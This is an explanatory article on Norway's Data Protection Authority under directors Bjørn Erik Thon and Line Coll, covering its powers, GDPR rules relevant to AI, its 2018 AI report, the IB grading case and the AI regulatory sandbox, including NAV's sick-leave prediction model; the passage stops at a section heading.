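# Datatilsynet's directors Bjørn Erik Thon and Line Coll and their approach to artificial intelligence

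## What the director of Datatilsynet does, and who has held the post since 2010

Datatilsynet is Norway's Data Protection Authority, the state agency that supervises how businesses and public bodies use information about people. It has existed since 1980. Denmark has a separate agency of the same name. Bjørn Erik Thon led the Norwegian authority from 2010 until February 2022, and Line Coll has led it since August of that year. Artificial intelligence became one of its main subjects during their tenures. AI systems that rank job applicants or analyse medical images are usually trained on data about people, which brings them under the GDPR, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Norway is outside the EU but adopts much of its law through the EEA agreement. The GDPR has applied there since 20 July 2018, and the EU AI Act is to follow by the same route.

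The director runs the authority, sets its internal rules and signs its annual report. Since a reorganisation in 2024, the heads of the legal sections have reported directly to the director. The director is also the person journalists usually quote.

### What the ministry can and cannot decide

Datatilsynet sits administratively under the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet). However, under section 20 of Norway's Personal Data Act, nobody may instruct the authority on individual cases or on its other professional work. The GDPR requires this independence of every data protection authority. The ministry also cannot reverse the authority's decisions, according to *Både vaktbikkje og førerhund?* ("Both watchdog and guide dog?"), an evaluation the ministry commissioned (Andersen, Nebben and Botheim, 2024).

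The ministry does control money and the terms of the director's job. Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Hovudinstruks for Datatilsynet* (2024), the standing instruction in force since January 2025, explains how. The King in Council, in practice the government, appoints the director for six years. Once a year the ministry discusses pay with the director, assesses the results and sets new targets. Legal independence therefore covers the authority's decisions in its cases, while the state still assesses the director as a manager.

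The ministry steers Datatilsynet mostly through an annual allocation letter (*tildelingsbrev*), which sets out the budget, goals, particular assignments and reporting deadlines. Any further steering must be done in another letter. Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Tildelingsbrev 2026* (2026) gave Datatilsynet NOK 91.6 million, including 6 million for its regulatory sandbox, which offers free guidance on real projects, and 3.9 million for a second sandbox under the EU AI Act. The ministry also told Datatilsynet to have a plan for using AI in its own work. The ministry can use the letter to give AI higher priority among Datatilsynet's tasks, but not to decide whether a particular AI system is lawful.

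An assignment in the letter can originate with Datatilsynet, so the letters don't only reflect political priorities. *Tildelingsbrev 2020* (2019), issued by Kommunal- og moderniseringsdepartementet, the ministry then responsible, did not include a sandbox. Datatilsynet had sent the ministry an outline of one on 1 November 2019, and in May 2020 the ministry issued a supplement to the letter granting NOK 3 million for a preliminary project along the lines Datatilsynet had proposed.

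The ministry could assign Datatilsynet work and pay for it, but it could not use the authority's powers of investigation, as a request about biometric data (measurements of features such as faces) showed. The Storting, Norway's parliament, had asked the government to look into how social media platforms store such data about Norwegian consumers. Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Tildelingsbrev 2025* (2024) gave Datatilsynet until 1 April 2025 to help gather the information. According to Datatilsynet's *Årsrapport for 2025*, the ministry wanted it to use its legal powers against six platforms. The authority replied on 24 March that it had no power to collect information on the ministry's behalf, and sent an account of what it already knew.

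### Complaints, inspections, fines and advice

Anyone who thinks an organisation has misused their data can complain to Datatilsynet, which must deal with every complaint. It once tried to simplify its handling of cases that it thought posed little threat to privacy, but the Privacy Appeals Board rejected the attempt. Complaints from private individuals rose from 902 in 2024 to 1,848 in 2025. Before that increase, Andersen and colleagues found that incoming cases largely determined the authority's work. Complaints took about a year to handle in 2023, compared with 101 days in Sweden and 85 in Denmark. Their outside evidence came from only 15 informants, and Coll sat on the project's reference group, but the handling times come from the three authorities' annual reports.

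The authority can choose whom to inspect. It carried out 119 inspections in 2023, 18 in 2024 and 55 in 2025. The number varies because one campaign can account for most of a year's inspections. In 2025, 50 of the 55 were checks by letter on how municipalities protect pupils' data in digital learning tools. Complaints can also prompt an inspection. In June 2026, the authority opened one into the media group Schibsted after more than 30 complaints and 100 enquiries about a scheme that makes readers of its regional newspapers pay to avoid tracking, according to Digi.no's *Datatilsynet åpner tilsyn med Schibsted* (2026). Schibsted denies breaking the law.

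If Datatilsynet finds a breach, it can issue a reprimand, order an organisation to correct or delete data, ban a use of data, or impose a fine. According to Datatilsynet's *Årsrapport for 2022*, the GDPR raised the maximum fine from ten times the basic amount in the national insurance scheme to 20 million euros or, for a company, 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. Heavy fines are still rare. Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Datatilsynets og Personvernnemndas årsrapportar for 2025* (2026), the government's report to parliament, lists two fines in 2025. One, of NOK 250,000, went to the municipality of Kristiansand because the website of a children's helpline had promised anonymity but passed data to third parties. In another 132 decisions the authority found a breach but imposed nothing, partly because sanctions take more casework than it had capacity for. Money from fines goes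 to the treasury, so the authority does not gain from imposing them.

Datatilsynet's other tools work by persuasion. It answers questions from the public (5,289 in 2025), publishes guides, runs the sandbox and writes consultation responses, which are formal comments on draft laws and other proposals. In December 2024 it commented on a proposed register of individual children in kindergartens and schools. A public debate followed, and the government changed the bill substantially.

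Datatilsynet also works through public debate. In its 2022 annual report it still described itself as an *ombud* for privacy, an advocate as well as an inspector, and listed media comments, talks, blog posts and podcasts as ways of filling that role. Andersen and colleagues found that it had since stopped using the word. They recommended that the ministry remove the role from the authority's instruction, and they wanted more emphasis on giving expert advice. Many of the organisations they interviewed had asked for more concrete help with what the rules allow, and several cited the sandbox as the model to follow.

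People and organisations can appeal Datatilsynet's decisions to the Privacy Appeals Board (Personvernnemnda), a seven-member body that the ministry cannot instruct. The board can review all aspects of a case, including how Datatilsynet used its discretion. Personvernnemnda's *Årsmelding 2022* (2023) reports that the board upheld a fine of NOK 4 million against the municipality of Østre Toten for poor data security, after a ransomware attack in 2021 had knocked out nearly all its services. In 2025 the board finished 23 cases and changed Datatilsynet's decision in eight of them, and it carried 105 cases over into 2026. A party that loses before the board can go to court. The dating app Grindr did so and lost in the district court in 2024 and in the court of appeal in 2025.

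### Staff and budget

In 2017, the last full year before the GDPR, the authority had 47 full-time equivalents and an allocation of NOK 50.6 million, according to Datatilsynet's *Årsrapport for 2017*. Its allocation for 2025 was NOK 87.0 million. It had 65 employees at the end of that year, but twelve were students in quarter-time posts. The work done in 2025 came to about 57 full-time equivalents, roughly a fifth more than in 2017. New cases roughly tripled over the same period, from 1,807 to 5,532. Under both directors, work on AI had to compete with this caseload for the time of the same few dozen lawyers and technologists.

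### The GDPR rules that bear on AI

The GDPR covers any information that someone can link to an identifiable person, and nearly anything an organisation might do with it, including collecting, storing or analysing it, or using it to train a model. Five of its rules come up often in connection with AI.

An organisation needs a *lawful basis* for each use of personal data. The regulation lists six, including consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, a public task, and a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the person's interests. Consent must be freely given, which is the issue in the Schibsted case. Training an AI model and later using it on people are different operations, so a basis for one may not cover the other.

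*Purpose limitation* means that an organisation must state why it collects data and may not then use the data for an incompatible purpose. Before a hospital could give the records it keeps for treating patients to a developer who wants to train a commercial product, it would need consent, support in law, or a good argument that the new purpose is compatible with the old one.

Under *data minimisation*, the organisation may use only the data that the purpose requires. This can conflict with machine learning, where more data often gives better results. A developer may still use a large dataset, but has to be able to explain why the system needs each kind of information, and why less data, or anonymous data, would not be enough.

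*Transparency* requires the organisation to tell people what it does with their data in language they can understand. This is hard if a model has learned patterns from millions of examples and its makers cannot fully explain a given result.

The last rule gives people a right not to be subject to *automated decisions*, which are made by a machine alone, when the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. A refusal of credit is one example. The rule still applies if an employee merely clicks "approve". There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and cases where a law allows such decisions. Even then, safeguards apply, normally including the chance to have a human review the case and to contest the outcome.

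Accountability underlies all five, meaning that the organisation must itself be able to show that it complies. Andersen and colleagues point out that the regulation creates a great need for guidance by combining this burden with vague, discretionary wording. The need is even greater for a new technology, because there are few decided cases to go by.

### A seat in Brussels without a vote

Datatilsynet interprets the GDPR together with the data protection authorities of the other EEA countries. They meet in the European Data Protection Board, which issues guidelines meant to keep interpretation uniform. Norway takes part on the same terms as the EU members, except that it cannot vote. In the 2017 report, Thon wrote that a country outside the EU always risks being left out, and he hoped for a good arrangement with the new board.

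Datatilsynet has no vote on the board, so it has to exert influence through drafting and argument. It took part in about 150 meetings under the board in 2025 and was especially involved in the guidelines on "consent or pay" schemes, a type of arrangement it is now inspecting at Schibsted. Andersen and colleagues call this participation Norway's most important way of influencing how the regulation is interpreted. It also limits what a Norwegian director can promise. Datatilsynet has largely dealt with the large platforms' training of AI models through the common European process.

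### Thon, Coll and the handover in 2022

Bjørn Erik Thon, a jurist, came to Datatilsynet in 2010 after serving as Consumer Ombudsman, the official who monitored marketing and contract terms on behalf of Norwegian consumers. In that job he had become used to arguing in public with large companies before he was responsible for data protection. He served two fixed terms, twelve years by the authority's count, and left in February 2022 to become Equality and Anti-Discrimination Ombud.

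Line Coll was a partner in the law firm Wikborg Rein when she was appointed director, according to MLex's *Line Coll new director at Norway's data protection authority* (2022). She specialised in technology and digitalisation, according to MLex's *Line Coll named new director of Norwegian data protection authority* (2022). She also knew the authority's work from serving on the Privacy Appeals Board, a seat she gave up on her appointment.

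Janne Stang Dahl, a department director at the authority, was acting director from 4 February 2022. The King in Council appointed Coll on 22 April, and she started on 1 August. Her six-year term therefore runs to the end of July 2028, and the government may reappoint her for one more. She still holds the post. In Digi.no's *Personopplysninger på avveie*, a news item from around September 2026, she comments as director on an inspection of three hotel chains whose guests had become targets of fraud.

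Whether a director should be able to serve a second term has been debated. In an undated submission to the government, Datatilsynet clearly preferred a renewable term, arguing that a small authority with a large and complicated field has to work strategically and that six years is too short for this. The natural objection is that a director who hopes for a second term has a reason not to annoy the government that grants it. Datatilsynet answered that the existing safeguards already secured the director's independence in practice.

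### The director's words as evidence

The director's statement (*Leders beretning*) opens every annual report. The ministry's current instruction requires it to give an overall assessment of the year's results, the main priorities and the circumstances that affected them, and to include the director's signature and the date. Thon and Coll both signed such statements for the same reader, so the statements are the best material for comparing the two over time. They are also self-assessments, addressed to the ministry that proposes the budget. Thon ended his 2017 statement by expressing satisfaction with a good year, and Coll ended hers for 2022 by concluding that the authority had reached its main goal. The topics a director chose to mention, and how early they appear, are more informative than the closing verdict.

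Decisions, guides, consultation responses and reports are the work of the authority as an institution. A decision binds the party it concerns, who can appeal it. A guide explains how the authority interprets the law, and staff in several sections may have worked on it. A report on AI from Thon's years is therefore good evidence of the authority's position under him, but weaker evidence of his personal views.

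The directors speak more personally and less formally in talks and interviews. In her slides for a December 2022 conference talk, *Synspunkter på forslagene fra Personvernkommisjonen*, Coll (2022) agreed with a government-appointed privacy commission that Norway needs a national privacy policy, and was "curious" how it would work in practice. In the statement she signed three months later, the authority wholeheartedly backed most of the commission's proposals and did not express that curiosity.

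In July 2026 Coll called for a quick study of whether Norway should regulate smart glasses more strictly, and suggested that parliament consider halting sales in the meantime, if the law allows it. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Datatilsynet*, the authority had not examined whether EEA rules would permit a ban. The digitalisation minister had already ruled out looking into a ban.

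## Bjørn Erik Thon on algorithms, power and ethics, 2010 to 2022

Datatilsynet came to artificial intelligence through its work on big data, the analysis of very large datasets from many sources. In 2013, three years after Thon took over, it published the report *Big data – personvernprinsipper under press* ("data protection principles under pressure"). It then published studies of tracking and the commercial use of personal data. Each January, the authority marks the international privacy day with the Norwegian Board of Technology (Teknologirådet). The 2016 report for that day described the "surveillance economy", in which companies such as Facebook and Google trade in their users' data.

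Until then, the main concern had been who collected data and who profited from it. *Personvern 2017* (2017), by Datatilsynet and Teknologirådet, also raised concerns about the decisions machines might make with that data. In the foreword, Thon and Teknologirådet's director, Tore Tennøe, wrote that AI and algorithms increasingly influenced services people depend on every day. They wrote that the technology could improve those services, but only by using large amounts of data about their users.

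### Banks, insurers and the welfare state

Datatilsynet wrote the chapter on finance. One of its examples was Kreditech, a German company that used machine learning on more than 20,000 data points per customer to predict who would repay a loan. Kreditech had earlier listed location, contact lists and social media activity among its sources. A credit agency based in Norway could not do this, because it needed a licence from Datatilsynet that specified which data it could use and excluded data older than three years.

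The GDPR was likely to end that licensing scheme. Datatilsynet expected the new rules on relevance and data minimisation to set limits instead, but it did not know how much freer the agencies would become. Thon welcomed the end of licences, writing in Datatilsynet's annual report for 2017 that their time had passed and that each sector had to take responsibility for following the law. He was thinking mainly of health care. In credit scoring, however, the change meant that the authority could no longer block a bad model in advance and would have to find it after a company had started using it.

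The polling company Opinion asked 1,001 Norwegians about such uses of data. Three quarters disliked the idea of credit scores based on their internet activity. Only 10 per cent wanted their insurer to take an active role in their health, but 62 per cent wanted the health service to warn them if their exercise or health data pointed to a lifestyle disease. 19 per cent were sceptical of the tax authorities using an automated system to identify likely fraudsters. The questions were worded differently, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but people seem to have cared more about who would use the data than about the method.

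Datatilsynet was stricter with public bodies. Big Insight, a Norwegian research centre, wanted to develop a model to detect benefit fraud for NAV, the labour and welfare administration. It asked for data on up to three million people who had received benefits or sick pay between 2000 and 2015, and wanted to combine their citizenship, diagnoses, work history and children's ages. Datatilsynet refused. The centre then applied for data on 100,000 people and was still waiting for approval when *Personvern 2017* came out.

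The two bodies also warned of a market in which people must "be tracked or pay", much like the choice Schibsted now gives its readers. In their example, if everyone who accepts a sensor in the car gets a cheap insurance policy, people with little money can no longer afford privacy.

They were optimistic about the law, writing that the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. They expected this right to matter more than the right to object to such decisions, which has several exceptions. Datatilsynet corrected this reading of the GDPR a year later.

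### Four people, part-time

In 2017 Datatilsynet set up an AI project staffed by a social scientist, a lawyer, a technologist and a communications specialist, all of whom had other main duties. It wanted to understand the technology and its consequences for privacy early, and to be heard in the public debate. It also wanted to supervise AI effectively, which required devising a method. At the end of the year it judged that it had achieved the first of these aims and was well on the way to defining its role as a supervisor. Datatilsynet grouped AI with drones, smart cities and self-driving cars, and this group took fewer resources than any of its other priorities.

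The group also had practical work to do. In 2017 the Storting passed an act on trials of self-driving vehicles that set aside data protection law so that it would not hinder the trials. Datatilsynet supported having an act but thought it should have addressed privacy and the ethics of using AI in traffic.

In November 2017 Datatilsynet launched its strategy for 2018–2020. The strategy described data as power and said that AI, big data and the internet of things (everyday objects connected to the internet) put particular strain on privacy. One of its six goals was a fairer balance of power between individuals on one side and companies and public bodies on the other. The authority planned to concentrate on organisations whose business model challenged privacy. It also wanted to promote privacy-friendly innovation, help organisations follow the rules, lead some international processes and be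 competent and forward-looking.

The remaining goal was to make individuals better able to protect their own privacy, which is somewhat at odds with the idea that they are the weaker party. In 2018 the authority gave people less specific advice and referred them to its website more often. It cited that goal as the reason, but the heavy workload from the GDPR was probably more pressing.

### The January 2018 report

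Datatilsynet presented its report *Artificial intelligence and privacy* (2018) to a full house of more than 300 people, with parallel gatherings in Bergen, Trondheim and Bodø. Thon, Laumann and Løland (2018) raised the question of whether AI can be trusted in the title of their 12 January article in the business newspaper *Dagens Næringsliv*, *Kunstig intelligens til å stole på?* Datatilsynet's report also starts with trust. People who doubt that others will handle their data properly may withhold information from their doctor or stop speaking freely online.

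The report is about specialised systems that recognise images, rank applicants or predict behaviour. Datatilsynet thought AI as versatile as a human was probably several decades away. It had found that most sectors used AI sparingly, and it had few AI cases of its own. It concluded that one could use AI and still protect people's data, but it saw four problems.

One was fairness, because a model trained on skewed data can discriminate even if nobody intends it to. The report's example was an American system that predicts reoffending and is used in decisions on bail and sentencing. The news organisation ProPublica concluded that it wrongly marked black defendants as high-risk twice as often as white ones. The developer disagreed but would not let outsiders examine its criteria and calculations, so defendants could not find out who was right.

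Purpose limitation was harder to apply, because the GDPR makes an exception for scientific research. An organisation may reuse data for research even if it collected them for something else. The regulation does not define scientific research, but its preface says the term should be read broadly, and Datatilsynet thought it could in some cases include the development of AI. Using a finished model to assess someone's credit is not research. Development and use are easy to tell apart if the model is static, meaning it stops learning once it is in use. But a dynamic model keeps learning. A tool that supports doctors' decisions, for example, may learn from every patient, and Datatilsynet could not say where research ended and ordinary use began. It left the matter for review once the GDPR was in force.

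Data minimisation is difficult because developers often do not know beforehand which data a model will need. The authority advised them to start with a limited dataset and follow the learning curve, which shows how much the model improves as they add data. When the curve flattens, more data no longer helps. How much accuracy is worth pursuing also depends on the purpose, so a developer can justify greater accuracy for a tool that diagnoses fatal illnesses than for one that targets advertisements.

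The fourth problem was transparency, and here Datatilsynet corrected the earlier reading. It pointed out that a right to have a particular decision explained appears only in the GDPR's preface, which is not legally binding. But it thought organisations still had to explain enough for people to use their other rights, such as the right to contest the result. Organisations did not need to reveal the model's inner workings, but they had to make clear why it reached a decision, or what would have to change to get a different outcome. A bank could do this by telling an applicant that the loan would have been approved if they had less existing debt.

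### The tax model

Both reports discuss a model that the Norwegian Tax Administration uses to choose which tax returns to check. Its developers tested about 500 variables, including age, life events, income and deductions, and kept 30. The model ranks returns by the risk of error, and employees then check the selected returns by hand. It is meant for returns with two deductions or fewer, where errors are hard to spot. About 17 per cent of these returns contain errors, according to *Personvern 2017*, compared with 71 per cent of those the model selected.

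Datatilsynet praised the reduction from 500 variables to 30 as a sign that an organisation need not use all the data it has. This is true of the model in use, but the developers had to process all 500 variables to find the 30, so data minimisation protected people's privacy much less during development.

Transparency was a bigger difficulty. The Tax Administration acknowledged that it did not necessarily know why the model ranked someone highly. An employee examines the return before anything happens to the taxpayer, so the ranking is probably not an automated decision under the GDPR. Datatilsynet nevertheless held that the general principle of transparency calls for an explanation similar to the one required for automated decisions when a human relies on a model's recommendation. The tax authorities probably could not have given a full explanation.

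The Board of Technology also raised a risk of unfairness in its chapter on public services. Investigators had uncovered several fraud networks in 2016, some made up largely of people of foreign origin. A model trained on such cases might direct checks at some groups and miss other kinds of fraud. Leaving out ethnicity would not solve this, because address and type of deduction can reveal much the same thing. Nobody reported that the tax model discriminated, but an agency that cannot explain its model will struggle to find out whether it does.

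### Inspecting a black box

The project's inspection method relied mostly on questioning the organisation. Inspectors would ask for documents on how it had chosen its training data and developed the model, and whether it had tested the results. If they doubted the answers, they could have the organisation demonstrate the system. Datatilsynet suggested hiring outside experts for the few cases that required a closer look inside the system. It admitted it rarely examined IT systems during inspections, and had asked for powers like the Norwegian Competition Authority's to secure evidence.

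The method depends on the GDPR's accountability rule. If an organisation cannot account for what its system does with personal data, the authority can fine it or ban the use, so a company gains nothing by saying its model is too complex to explain. The approach works less well when an organisation has good paperwork but a bad model, because the authority would then need the technical expertise it said it might have to buy.

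Datatilsynet gave separate recommendations to developers, suppliers, buyers, the public and politicians. Many restated duties under the GDPR. Its advice to buyers was more practical. It recommended that they assess the risks before buying a system and test it regularly for hidden discrimination. It advised suppliers to keep in mind that the results of some types of model cannot be explained. It recommended that politicians make sure that supervisory authorities have the expertise they need, and that the public sector sets a good example.

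The report also listed technical methods, none of which the authority had evaluated in practice. In federated learning, each phone or other device downloads a shared model, improves it with its own data and sends back only the changes, so the data never leave the device. A central server averages the changes into a new version of the model. Differential privacy adds noise to a database's answers. Anyone can then study overall trends, but the answers stay nearly the same whether or not a given person is in the database.

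Datatilsynet had also written a discussion paper on AI for the International Working Group on Data Protection in Telecommunications, a forum of data protection authorities known as the Berlin Group, and expected a central role in the group's report. The opening of the group's *Working Paper on Privacy and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) is nearly identical to that of the Norwegian report. Both attribute the interest in AI to its potential for better services, "commercial breakthroughs and financial gains", but the international version calls that potential "perceived".

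### "People, politics and power"

Thon mentioned AI only in two lists of topics in his statement for 2017. AI took up about half of his next statement, in Datatilsynet's *Årsrapport for 2018*. He built that statement around the claim that privacy is about people, politics and power, not data.

Thon pointed to the world's most valuable companies to show that data had become power. In 2018 the top seven were all technology companies, with vast amounts of data and enough money to buy their competitors. Ten years earlier most of the top companies had been in energy. He also gave two examples that he said showed data analysis can influence elections. The British authority was investigating the use of data in the Brexit campaign, and he wrote that much suggested data had helped Donald Trump to win. This argument was weaker, because an investigation into whether campaigners misused data cannot show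 that they changed the result.

Thon then asked whether society wants what these companies do, even if most of it is probably legal. That question suits an advocate more than an inspector, and the authority still saw itself as both. Thon thought AI made the question urgent. People "are being phased out of decisions", he wrote, while algorithms make choices that the human brain can neither foresee nor check. His examples were loans, insurance, creditworthiness and the length of prison sentences. Earlier that year, the authority's own report had found only limited use of AI in Norway, so he was warning about the future more than describing Norwegian practice. He expected the development to speed up.

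His response was a declaration on ethical AI that the international privacy conference had adopted in Brussels that autumn. According to Thon, it was inspired by the Nuremberg Code, the rules on human experiments drawn up after the Second World War. He summarised its six principles as follows:

- Fairness: those who develop and use AI must respect people's interests and their expectations of how others will use their data.
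- Openness: systems must be transparent, since people cannot easily challenge an answer that comes without reasons.
- Individual rights: people should have access to their data, an explanation of decisions made by machines, and a way to complain.
- Accountability: organisations must evaluate the effects of their systems and make sure that they do not treat individuals differently without good reason.
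- "Built-in ethics": developers must follow the principles of privacy by design.
- Non-discrimination: developers must prevent prejudiced decisions, partly by using data that are correct, current and representative.

This ethics declaration is close to existing law. The GDPR already required fairness, openness, accountability and privacy by design. The clearest addition is the right to an explanation, which, according to the January report, appeared only in the regulation's non-binding preface. Thon now endorsed it as an ethical principle, though a conference declaration could not make it enforceable. His summary does not list purpose limitation and data minimisation, two of the four problems in the January report, as separate principles. Both restrict the data that goes into a system, whereas Thon's statement was mainly about the decisions the system produces.

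### The International Baccalaureate's grades

In 2020 Datatilsynet had a chance to apply the fairness principle to a statistical model that affected Norwegian students. The International Baccalaureate (IB), which awards a school diploma in many countries, had cancelled its spring exams because of the pandemic and used the model to calculate grades. Many graduates and parents complained to the Norwegian Ministry of Education and Research, which asked the IB to explain how its method differed from normal grading.

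Datatilsynet also wrote to the IB, asking how it processed the results and whether it complied with seven aspects of the GDPR, according to Privacy International's *International Baccalaureate grade-predicting algorithm reinforces historical inequalities*. The IB declined to publish the model and denied that it was an algorithm. Whether it was one made little difference to the authority's case because a student's grades are personal data, as the Nanovic Institute's *How Norwegian students' privacy rights might protect their futures* points out.

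Datatilsynet then notified the IB that it intended to order corrections to grades based on "school context" and "historical data". The IB had until 21 August to object, according to *Will ICO have to investigate the International Baccalaureate algorithm?* (2020), an article by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya. Tobias Judin, Datatilsynet's head of international work, explained the authority's reasoning in a comment quoted in the University of Bergen's *Spring guest lectures in data protection and GDPR*. He said the model had grouped students by their school's past results, although all students are different, and that this was unfair to hard-working students who unexpectedly lost educational opportunities.

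This is compatible with the authority's worry in the 2017 report that insurers would judge people too individually, though it seems at first to reverse it. Data about other people can be a fair basis for an insurance premium, because insurance exists to spread risk across a group, but can be a poor basis for a grade, which is supposed to describe one student's work.

Around 17 August, before the deadline, the IB adjusted its results and promised that no student would receive a lower grade than before. *Ofqual and the International Baccalaureate* (2020), a blog post from the time, says the IB may have been responding to the Norwegian notice, but the IB was also under pressure from students and other critics. The notice was a draft and did not bind the IB, so the case is better evidence of how Datatilsynet understood fairness than of its power to correct an algorithm.

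### From essay to progress report

Thon signed his statement for Datatilsynet's *Årsrapport for 2020* on 1 March 2021. He did not mention the IB, the balance of power or ethics in it, although the balance of power was still among the goals listed elsewhere in the report. He wrote mostly about how the pandemic had upset the authority's plans. Its inspection of Smittestopp, the government's infection-tracing app, affected its priorities more than any other case. The change in subject need not mean that he had lost interest, since he used the whole statement to account for an unusual year.

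AI appeared only in a paragraph on the new regulatory sandbox. Datatilsynet had been waiting for the sandbox since at least January 2020, when it welcomed the government's national AI strategy, according to MLex's *Norwegian data watchdog welcomes privacy safeguards in national AI strategy* (2020). Thon reported that the authority had hired staff and set admission criteria on schedule. Because the sandbox had its own funding, it had diverted few resources from other work. He also noted that the authority had carried out no major studies in 2020, though it would in a normal year. Its earlier thinking about AI had come from such studies, and the sandbox would let it work on real systems with the organisations building them.

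## The regulatory sandbox under both directors, 2020 to 2026

Regulatory sandboxes began in finance, where regulators in several countries let companies test new services on a limited number of customers, for a limited time and under close supervision. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection authority, set up a version for innovative uses of personal data. Datatilsynet took much of its working method from the British sandbox, but at first accepted only projects that involved AI.

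Datatilsynet had already sent the ministry its outline for a sandbox when the government announced one in its AI strategy of January 2020. According to *Evaluering av Datatilsynets sandkasse for kunstig intelligens* (Stenstadvold, Eriksen and Markussen, 2023), the government hoped to shorten the time from development to launch. It also wanted the authorities to spot risks early and learn where they needed to write guidance.

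Kommunal- og moderniseringsdepartementet explained in its *Tildelingsbrev 2021* (2021) why it was funding the sandbox. The data protection rules were complicated and the penalties could be severe, so many organisations did not use the freedom the rules gave them. The ministry granted NOK 4 million and let Datatilsynet charge another NOK 5 million to five other ministries. In the same letter it asked Datatilsynet to try to reduce its staff, which was awkward because the sandbox consists mostly of employees' time.

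The ministries otherwise left the design to Datatilsynet. Their representatives told the evaluators that they had held back out of respect for the agency's independence, and that they also knew little about sandboxes.

The sandbox opened under Thon in autumn 2020, with the stated aim of stimulating ethical and responsible innovation in AI. Kari Laumann, who worked at Datatilsynet and had written about trustworthy AI with Thon in 2018, condensed the message to "privacy + innovation = true" in *Hvorfor en sandkasse om personvern og KI?* (Laumann, 2020), her slides for a talk in November 2020. She described a sandbox as a controlled test environment for organisations that want to experiment. The tone was more hopeful than in Thon's statement for 2018, which warned about people being phased out of decisions.

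### From application to final report

Applicants first went through a short round to establish whether their project was suitable, then refined it in dialogue with Datatilsynet. The project had to involve AI, but applicants could use a system they had bought from someone else. It also had to benefit individuals or society, stand to gain from the guidance, and fall under Datatilsynet's jurisdiction. Datatilsynet preferred questions where the law was uncertain and the answer would be useful to others.

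An internal group of people with different professional backgrounds interviewed every applicant. An outside reference group helped judge the benefit to society. Its members came from Innovation Norway (the state's business development agency), the Norwegian Computing Center, the professional association Tekna and the Equality and Anti-Discrimination Ombud. Datatilsynet's management made the final choice.

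Each participant then agreed a plan with Datatilsynet that set out what help it needed. Under the framework, a project was expected to have three to five workshops over three to six months, with a team that could include lawyers, technologists, social scientists and communications staff. The team might help to assess privacy risks or suggest technical and legal solutions. Work on the final report began during the project, and Datatilsynet had the main responsibility for it. Datatilsynet published the plan and the report so that other organisations could learn from the project and participants would not gain an unfair advantage over competitors.

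Participants remain responsible for following the law throughout, because Datatilsynet cannot exempt them from it. Datatilsynet offers advice and says it does not intend to take corrective measures against participants while they are in the sandbox. It does not approve their products or, despite Laumann's definition, provide a test platform or technical infrastructure.

Some early applicants had probably misunderstood this. According to the evaluators, many of them mainly wanted to know whether they had a lawful basis for using their data. Datatilsynet was more interested in exploring other kinds of questions, but this one was decisive for NAV.

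### NAV's model for predicting sick leave

The first four participants, including NAV, started in late March 2021. One of the others wanted to detect disease from the way genes switch on and off, another to profile employees by the security risk they posed, and the third to analyse how pupils used digital teaching materials.

When someone has been on sick leave for a long time, the law requires NAV to hold a meeting with that person, the employer and the doctor before week 26, unless it is clearly unnecessary. NAV has to decide as early as week 17, so its advisers must judge whether the person will have recovered nine weeks later. NAV suspected that its advisers called too many meetings, and had built a machine learning model to predict how long each absence would last. An adviser would see the prediction, along with three factors pointing to a longer absence and three pointing to a shorter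 one, before deciding whether to call a meeting.

Datatilsynet's *Sluttrapport fra sandkasseprosjektet med NAV* (2022) questions whether NAV could lawfully have developed the model at all. NAV had entered the sandbox with a nearly finished tool and thorough legal assessments, so the project had looked likely to be mostly a quality check.

When a public body relies on a public task as its lawful basis, the task must have support in national law, as must the use of health data for social security purposes. The law need not mention the exact use, but it must be clear enough for people to foresee what the state may do with their data, and the more intrusive the use, the clearer it should be. NAV relied on the provision about the meetings and on general rules on collecting information for its cases.

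Datatilsynet considered the model's development and use separately, as it had done in its January 2018 report. To develop the model, NAV needed data on many people who had previously been on sick leave, including their diagnoses, earlier absences and free text from their sick notes. These people were no longer on sick leave, so NAV did not need the data to follow them up. The provisions NAV cited concerned whether a particular person needs a meeting. Datatilsynet doubted that they were clear enough to cover training a model on former users' data.

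Using the finished model was easier to defend. Datatilsynet states in the summary of its report that NAV has a legal basis for this, but in the full assessment it writes only that NAV *may* have one, provided that it also has a basis for developing the model. The full assessment deserves more weight because it contains the reasoning, and it implies that NAV could not count on being allowed to use the tool it had brought to the sandbox.

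NAV also hoped to automate the whole process eventually. Datatilsynet thought the GDPR's rule on automated decisions might prevent a machine from calling people to meetings, because someone who fails to attend can in the worst case lose their sick pay. A decision not to hold a meeting might fall outside the rule, as long as the person had a real opportunity to ask for one. Even if an adviser made the decision, a busy one might accept every recommendation. Datatilsynet therefore wanted NAV to train its advisers and to check whether their decisions had become automatic in practice.

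Fairness was also difficult to test, because NAV could not tell whether the model disadvantaged a group without knowing who belonged to it. Datatilsynet was less concerned about testing with data the model already used than about adding new sensitive data just for the test, which would need a separate legal assessment. It discussed discrimination with the Equality and Anti-Discrimination Ombud but did not find a complete solution. However, the model could make it possible to measure unfair treatment that already went unnoticed in NAV's offices.

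Datatilsynet concluded that NAV would need clear support in new legislation to develop the model further. It saw this as an advantage, because a bill goes through public consultation and would give the state's use of AI a democratic basis. The conclusion was advice, not a decision, so NAV still had to make its own legal assessment. NAV could seek a change in the law or go ahead at its own risk against the authority's published view. The finding also mattered to other public bodies, because the laws that let them use personal data are rarely written with machine learning in mind.

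### A permanent scheme with a wider name

The sandbox started as a two-year trial for "responsible artificial intelligence". In autumn 2022, shortly after Coll became director, the government proposed making it permanent as a sandbox for "privacy-friendly innovation and digitalisation". The ministry confirmed this in its allocation letter of 6 January 2023, and after that Datatilsynet could take on projects that did not involve AI.

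The ministry justified the permanent scheme in almost the same words as in 2021, citing complicated rules and the fear of penalties, but it now worried about "new services" instead of "new technology". Since the fear of penalties had never been specific to AI, the wider mandate suited the original argument better than the old mandate had. The evaluation cannot have prompted the change, because it came out four months later.

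AI remained a large part of the sandbox's work. In December 2024 Datatilsynet published its report on LawAi, an AI tool from the company Juridisk ABC, according to DataGuidance's *Norway* (2024). In 2025 Datatilsynet noted great interest from organisations that wanted to use language models.

### The evaluation of May 2023

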